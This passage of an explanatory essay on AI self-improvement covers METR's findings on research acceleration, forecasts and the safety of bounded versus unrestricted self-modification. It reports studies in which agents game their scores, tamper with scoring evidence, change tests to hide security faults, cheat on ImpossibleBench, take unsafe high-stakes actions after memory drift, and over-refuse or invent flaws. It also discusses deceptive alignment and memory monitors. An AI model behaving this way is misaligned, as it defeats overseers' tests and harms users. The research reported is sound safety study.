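The index has weaknesses too. AP reports METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or language model can grade, and not to messy ones. Self-training also works best on well-specified tasks, so the index may be measuring the part of the loop that runs fastest. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going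 faster. That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence means that outsiders have to take METR's judgement partly on trust.

OpenAI's figures suggest a milder change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, not 90%, though the comparison mixes two versions of the index and two periods.

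METR's result is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one company, but much weaker evidence of runaway improvement, which requires each increase in capability to raise the pace again. If a point on the index always stood for the same percentage gain in capability, a straight line would mean r = 1 and an upward bend would fit r above 1. It is not clear that the index works like that, and a bend can have other causes, such as a new method that raises the pace only once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories developed reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

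### What the laboratory keeps fixed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in December 2026 that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, which measures how well the underlying model predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reproduces his figures for several OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
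|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because of the reinforcement learning that followed pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores lower than o1. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and far fewer for some.

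This counts against the idea that progress must stop when training runs stop growing. It doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power, and so do the experiments people run to find out how to do it well.

The table also shows that OpenAI changed the design between models, such as GPT-4o and o3, while each model trained within a fixed design and did not turn itself into the next. The architecture is therefore fixed if "the system" means one model, but almost nothing is fixed if it means the whole laboratory, including its staff, models and computers. The laboratory can change the network's layout, the learning rule, the training tasks and the tests, and it can hire people who disagree with its existing choices. Its lasting constraints are mostly practical, such as how many chips it can get and how long a training run takes.

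A plateau in a small loop is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory's progress will level off, because someone can replace a checker that has stopped being useful. Likewise, if Anthropic's progress keeps accelerating, that will not show that any one model can improve itself without limit.

### Those who expect runaway improvement soon

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), argues that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

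Their case rests partly on the kind of work AI research involves. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI systems already code well enough to automate a major part of it. He co-founded Anthropic, so he is well placed to know but also has an interest in the answer. If most research consists of writing software, running experiments and fixing what breaks, agents that improve at these tasks will soon do most of the research.

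METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

Recent forecasts have also underestimated the speed of progress. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), written early in the year, predicted that models would double the pace of research at AI companies around early 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic reached that level by October 2026. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These errors are a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously. But a forecaster who misjudged when the pace would double could still be right about what happens afterwards, since the first doubling may come from automating the easiest work.

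Kwa's model of AI development, published in METR's notes in February 2026, predicts that AI research will be 99% automated around 2032, about five years later than Todd's date. The model predates METR's study of Anthropic.

### Those who expect it to level off

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a different reason for doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI laboratories were paying for huge numbers of custom exercises to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argued that most of this effort would be pointless if models were close to learning on the job as people do, so the laboratories' spending suggested that they did not expect this soon. He also found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build that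 ability.

Patel's evidence about spending is a year old, and he mentions another explanation for it himself, which is that teaching a skill once in training may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. His main argument applies to full automation, not acceleration, since models that learn poorly on the job have still helped Anthropic go faster. He also had doubts only about the short term, and expected explosive progress in the long run.

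Others expect self-improvement to level off because the easy improvements run out. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) uses the example of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One deep improvement, a new optimiser called Muon, came from original research and cut the training time by 21%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* (2026), 82 improvements have together made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4% each. METR estimates that a speed-up of 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that fail. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, they made only small gains.

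The contest is a fairly good model of one kind of research, because anyone can check the result by timing the training. By the survey's ranking, this work should be relatively easy for AI, which makes the small gains more significant. However, contestants must train the same small model to the same standard, whereas a laboratory that runs out of improvements to one design can switch to another.

Chen, Wang and Qu suggest a middle course. They expect the lasting gains to come from methods, such as tested procedures, debugged skills and organised experience, while the models' raw ability grows much more slowly. A mature self-improving system would then look more like a well-run profession than an intelligence explosion. Most of the agents in their survey fit this description, but those agents had fixed models, so their raw ability could hardly have grown. In AI laboratories, the models have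 also been improving quickly.

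## Is the bounded kind safer?

Suppose the algebra team wants some assurance that next month's version of its program will be as trustworthy as today's. If the program can change only its stored identities, its choice of exercises and its rule for giving up, the team can study the learning code once and rely on what it finds. The program can't edit the two hundred test exercises, so the team can compare a score from March with one from October. When something goes wrong, the team knows where to look. If the program can also rewrite its learning code and its test, the team loses all these advantages.

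This is a point in favour of bounded self-improvement, but it shows only that people can know how the system learns. What the system learns also depends on its tasks and experience, and much of the trouble researchers have measured comes from them.

### Aims that nobody chose

Training searches for network weights that score well. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that this search may find a network that itself searches, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that best serves some goal. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. The programmers specify the goal that training rewards but not the network's own goal, which only has to match the rewarded goal on the training tasks.

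Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the safety properties of a training process may not carry over to the system it produces. They also describe a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a network pursues the rewarded goal only as a means to a different one. Tests during training would be unlikely to reveal this, because the network would do well on them.

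In 2019 this was mostly theory, but experiments have since supported parts of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the inner search in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without a built-in planning procedure. From the network's activity, they could predict which way it would later push a box off each square. Its plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it dropped routes that were blocked. When the researchers altered a plan inside the network, the network's behaviour changed to match.

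That agent planned towards the goal its trainers had rewarded. The coin experiment showed an agent pursuing the wrong goal, but didn't show that it planned. The evidence for planning and for a wrong goal therefore comes from separate systems, which supports the argument less strongly than seeing both in one system would.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how aims depend on training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most of them with one object first and then another. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. They gave every object a score for each agent, and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would choose more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs not used to set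 the scores.

After a second round of training with a new object as the goal, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing their order could change an agent's final preferences considerably. All the agents learned by the same rule, so studying that rule alone would not have revealed any agent's preferences.

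There is some support for the view that the bounded kind is safer. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicted much of an agent's behaviour from its training history, including for kinds of training they had not used to fit the model. Such predictions would presumably be harder if the learning rule kept changing. But the agents were small networks in toy mazes, and nobody has an equally simple description of everything a language model has been trained on.

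### A high score for the wrong thing

A fixed evaluation criterion can be wrong in the same way every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The criterion was people's judgement, and the systems learned to satisfy it without achieving its purpose. DeepSeek had a similar problem when it used other models' judgements to train R1.

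*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a side experiment in which an agent gamed its score. The system's language model sometimes pretended to use a tool and made up the result, so the researchers ran the system for 150 rounds to find agents that didn't do this. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another got a perfect score without solving it, by interfering with the evidence that the scoring relied on, despite an instruction to leave that evidence alone. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that gaming was more frequent when agents could see it.

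The evaluator stayed fixed, but the agent could edit part of the evaluator's input. This is a reason for tighter bounds, since the trick would have failed if the agent had been unable to edit the record-keeping code. The archive also helped by keeping a history of changes that people could read. In the main experiments, the team found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

The systems that learned to be convincing needed only to give answers and receive feedback, so tighter bounds would not have helped. Liu and van der Schaar add that a fixed, human-designed improvement process can become misaligned as an agent's abilities grow. An expert may easily fool a marker who can reliably grade a beginner. Somebody therefore has to notice when a fixed criterion stops measuring the right thing.

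### Harmless memories, harmful behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from language-model agents that keep notes while their weights stay frozen. Several teams have found that these agents can become less safe as they get better at their work, even though their architecture does not change.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write down strategies that had helped. With these strategies in memory, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. For the remaining requests, about a quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded.

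Longer inputs can distract a model, which might have explained the change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this by replacing the agents' stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that three of the agents carried out:

| Model | Without experience | With experience of harmless tasks | With longer instructions instead |
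|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the memories therefore caused the change, even though every task behind them was harmless. Zhao and colleagues found the same direction of change in all seven models they tested. They attribute this to the memories recording how to get things done but not when to stop. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse some harmless requests.

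Those models are no longer the best available. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In one experiment, agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation, and they wrote notes about this. In a new session, they faced simulated decisions with much higher stakes, such as whether to send $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without the notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With them, Sonnet did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task.

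Careless note-taking may explain some of the unsafe actions. A judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said, since "no need to check with me" about one file had become a rule for everything. But giving the agents a full transcript of the original session still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%, so they also applied accurate memories too widely.

Another of the experiments comes close to depth 5, where the algebra program rewrites its test. Agents first repaired outdated tests for working software, and rightly so. They then worked on broken software whose tests were correct. In one case, the software gave unknown users an administrator's powers. With notes from the earlier repairs, three of the models hid security faults like this one in 77% to 80% of attempts, usually by changing the test to expect the faulty result. Without notes, they hid them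 in at most 15% of attempts.

The same notes affected how agents behaved on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of tasks without notes and 74% with them. Across the five models tested, agents edited the benchmark's own tests in 18% of attempts without notes and 36% with them. An agent that can edit a test can therefore learn to tamper with it by keeping notes, without changing its own code or weights.

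It is unclear whether better models will avoid this. Within the Sonnet and Opus families, cheating rose more in the newer model. Cheating by Fable 5, the strongest model tested, hardly changed, from 18% to 19%. But when given notes from users who had suffered from lenient feedback, it found non-existent flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes. Liang and colleagues designed many of their scenarios to bring out harm and mostly tested one company's models, so their figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

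### Do tests stay valid?

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, checked whether a safety test remains valid when only the agent's memory changes. They simulated office assistants at a medical practice and a university, each handling about 4,000 requests. After every 200 requests, they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 test requests. They attributed a failure to memory only if the same model without memory had responded safely. A typical failure was using one patient's records in a reply to another.

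Failures generally increased as the memory filled up, reaching a rate of about 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old material. Shuffling the earlier requests mostly left the upward trend in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. The researchers had picked test requests that were likely to cause failures, which makes the rates high but doesn't explain why they rose.

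A test on an assistant's first day is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in its sixth month, even if its architecture hasn't changed. Regular testing helps, but it can miss a sudden change. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent that behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. The agent began to treat refunds as the way to please customers, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

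The fixed parts of the office assistants made a large difference. Assistants whose memory favoured recent material failed roughly 10% to 20% of the time, however long they had been working. This is good evidence for the bounded approach, because it shows that designers can limit the danger by choosing the right architecture. The drawback is that these assistants make less use of what they learned months ago.

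The claim that people can inspect the changes is also only partly true. Anyone can read and delete a note, which is much easier than interpreting millions of altered weights. But Liang and colleagues found that a note's breadth did not reliably predict how much harm it would do, so reading the notes is not enough. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had more success with a monitor that checks the retrieved memories before the assistant answers. It caught 97% to 98% of failures in the two office settings, though roughly half its alarms were false.

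Simple repairs helped less. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

None of this shows that self-modification is safer. Shao and colleagues also let an automatic process rewrite the program around a language model to improve its coding, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new program made three attempts at each request and tended to pick the most detailed answer, even when the detail made it more harmful. This experiment used a different model with a much lower refusal rate at the start, so we can't tell from it which kind of change does more damage.

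### Educate it or prove it safe?

In interviews in 2012, Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall both rejected the idea that people should prove an AI system safe before building it. Wang argued that an adaptive system's behaviour depends strongly on its experience as well as its design, so its makers have to educate it to be friendly. He said they still could not prove it friendly, because proof is possible only in mathematics and any prediction about the world may fail. He asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. Hall compared the demand to requiring proof from someone's DNA that they would never sin, and wanted standard quality assurance and testing instead.

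The memory experiments support Wang's premise. The same model acted safely or unsafely depending on which chores it had done, and nobody could have predicted this from its design alone. The experiments give less support to his remedy, education, because the agents drew bad lessons even from harmless chores. The comparison with raising a child is also too reassuring, because a company can run thousands of copies of an agent with the same fault.

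Wang and Hall's best reply is that education and testing can continue for as long as the system is learning. Airlines inspect a plane for as long as it flies, without ever having proved that it won't crash. Continued testing is a sensible standard for a system that changes slowly enough for its testers to keep up and whose failures people can survive. It is much less reassuring for a system that improves quickly or might behave well only when watched.

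Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, was more concerned with systems that can change their own design. He says in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019) that people need to trust all of the modifications such a system makes, including ones nobody can predict.

As one solution, he considers allowing only limited kinds of improvement, such as software updates and extra memory, but he rejects this for two reasons. Sorting safe changes from unsafe ones might take as much understanding as solving the whole problem. The restriction would also avoid the real goal, which is to let an agent build a successor too capable for people to check directly. People would have to rely on the agent's reasoning about its successor.

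Kumar explains a problem with such reasoning in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019). Suppose a parent agent builds a child that acts only when it has proved an action safe. The parent needs to know that whatever the child proves is true. If the child reasons by the same rules, the parent has to establish that its own rules are reliable. But under Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent proof system of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency.

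One partial way around this is to require a proof that an action is safe for some unspecified number of later steps, rather than for all future use. Kumar's team tried to build a toy agent on this principle and check it with a computer. They completed much of the groundwork but found the task a massive undertaking.

Wang could fairly answer that even a finished proof would depend on its assumptions about the world, as with the Gödel machine. Kumar's side could reasonably reply that a guarantee can be useful without covering everything. Engineers might prove something narrow, such as that no permitted change can alter the evaluator, and test the rest. Such proofs should be easier when the architecture is fixed. A bounded system could therefore have guarantees about its fixed parts and continual testing of what it learns, which would partly satisfy both sides.

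### Where companies and lawmakers draw the line

Some AI companies publish frameworks listing the model abilities that would require stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include thresholds for AI that does AI research. The companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model reaches the lower threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. By comparison, METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was a doubling of the pace, measured from a different baseline.

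Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) set one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) likewise had one threshold for substantially accelerating AI development and another for automating the work of whole research teams.

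In the United States, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These company thresholds, and the draft law as Transformer describes it, depend on how fast AI improves and how much of the research it does, not on whether the improvement is bounded or unrestricted. That is reasonable if the main worry is progress too fast for people to manage, because a laboratory could reach that speed with models that never edit their own code. But an office assistant that gradually learns to skip its safety checks could become dangerous without speeding up AI research, and so without crossing any of these thresholds.
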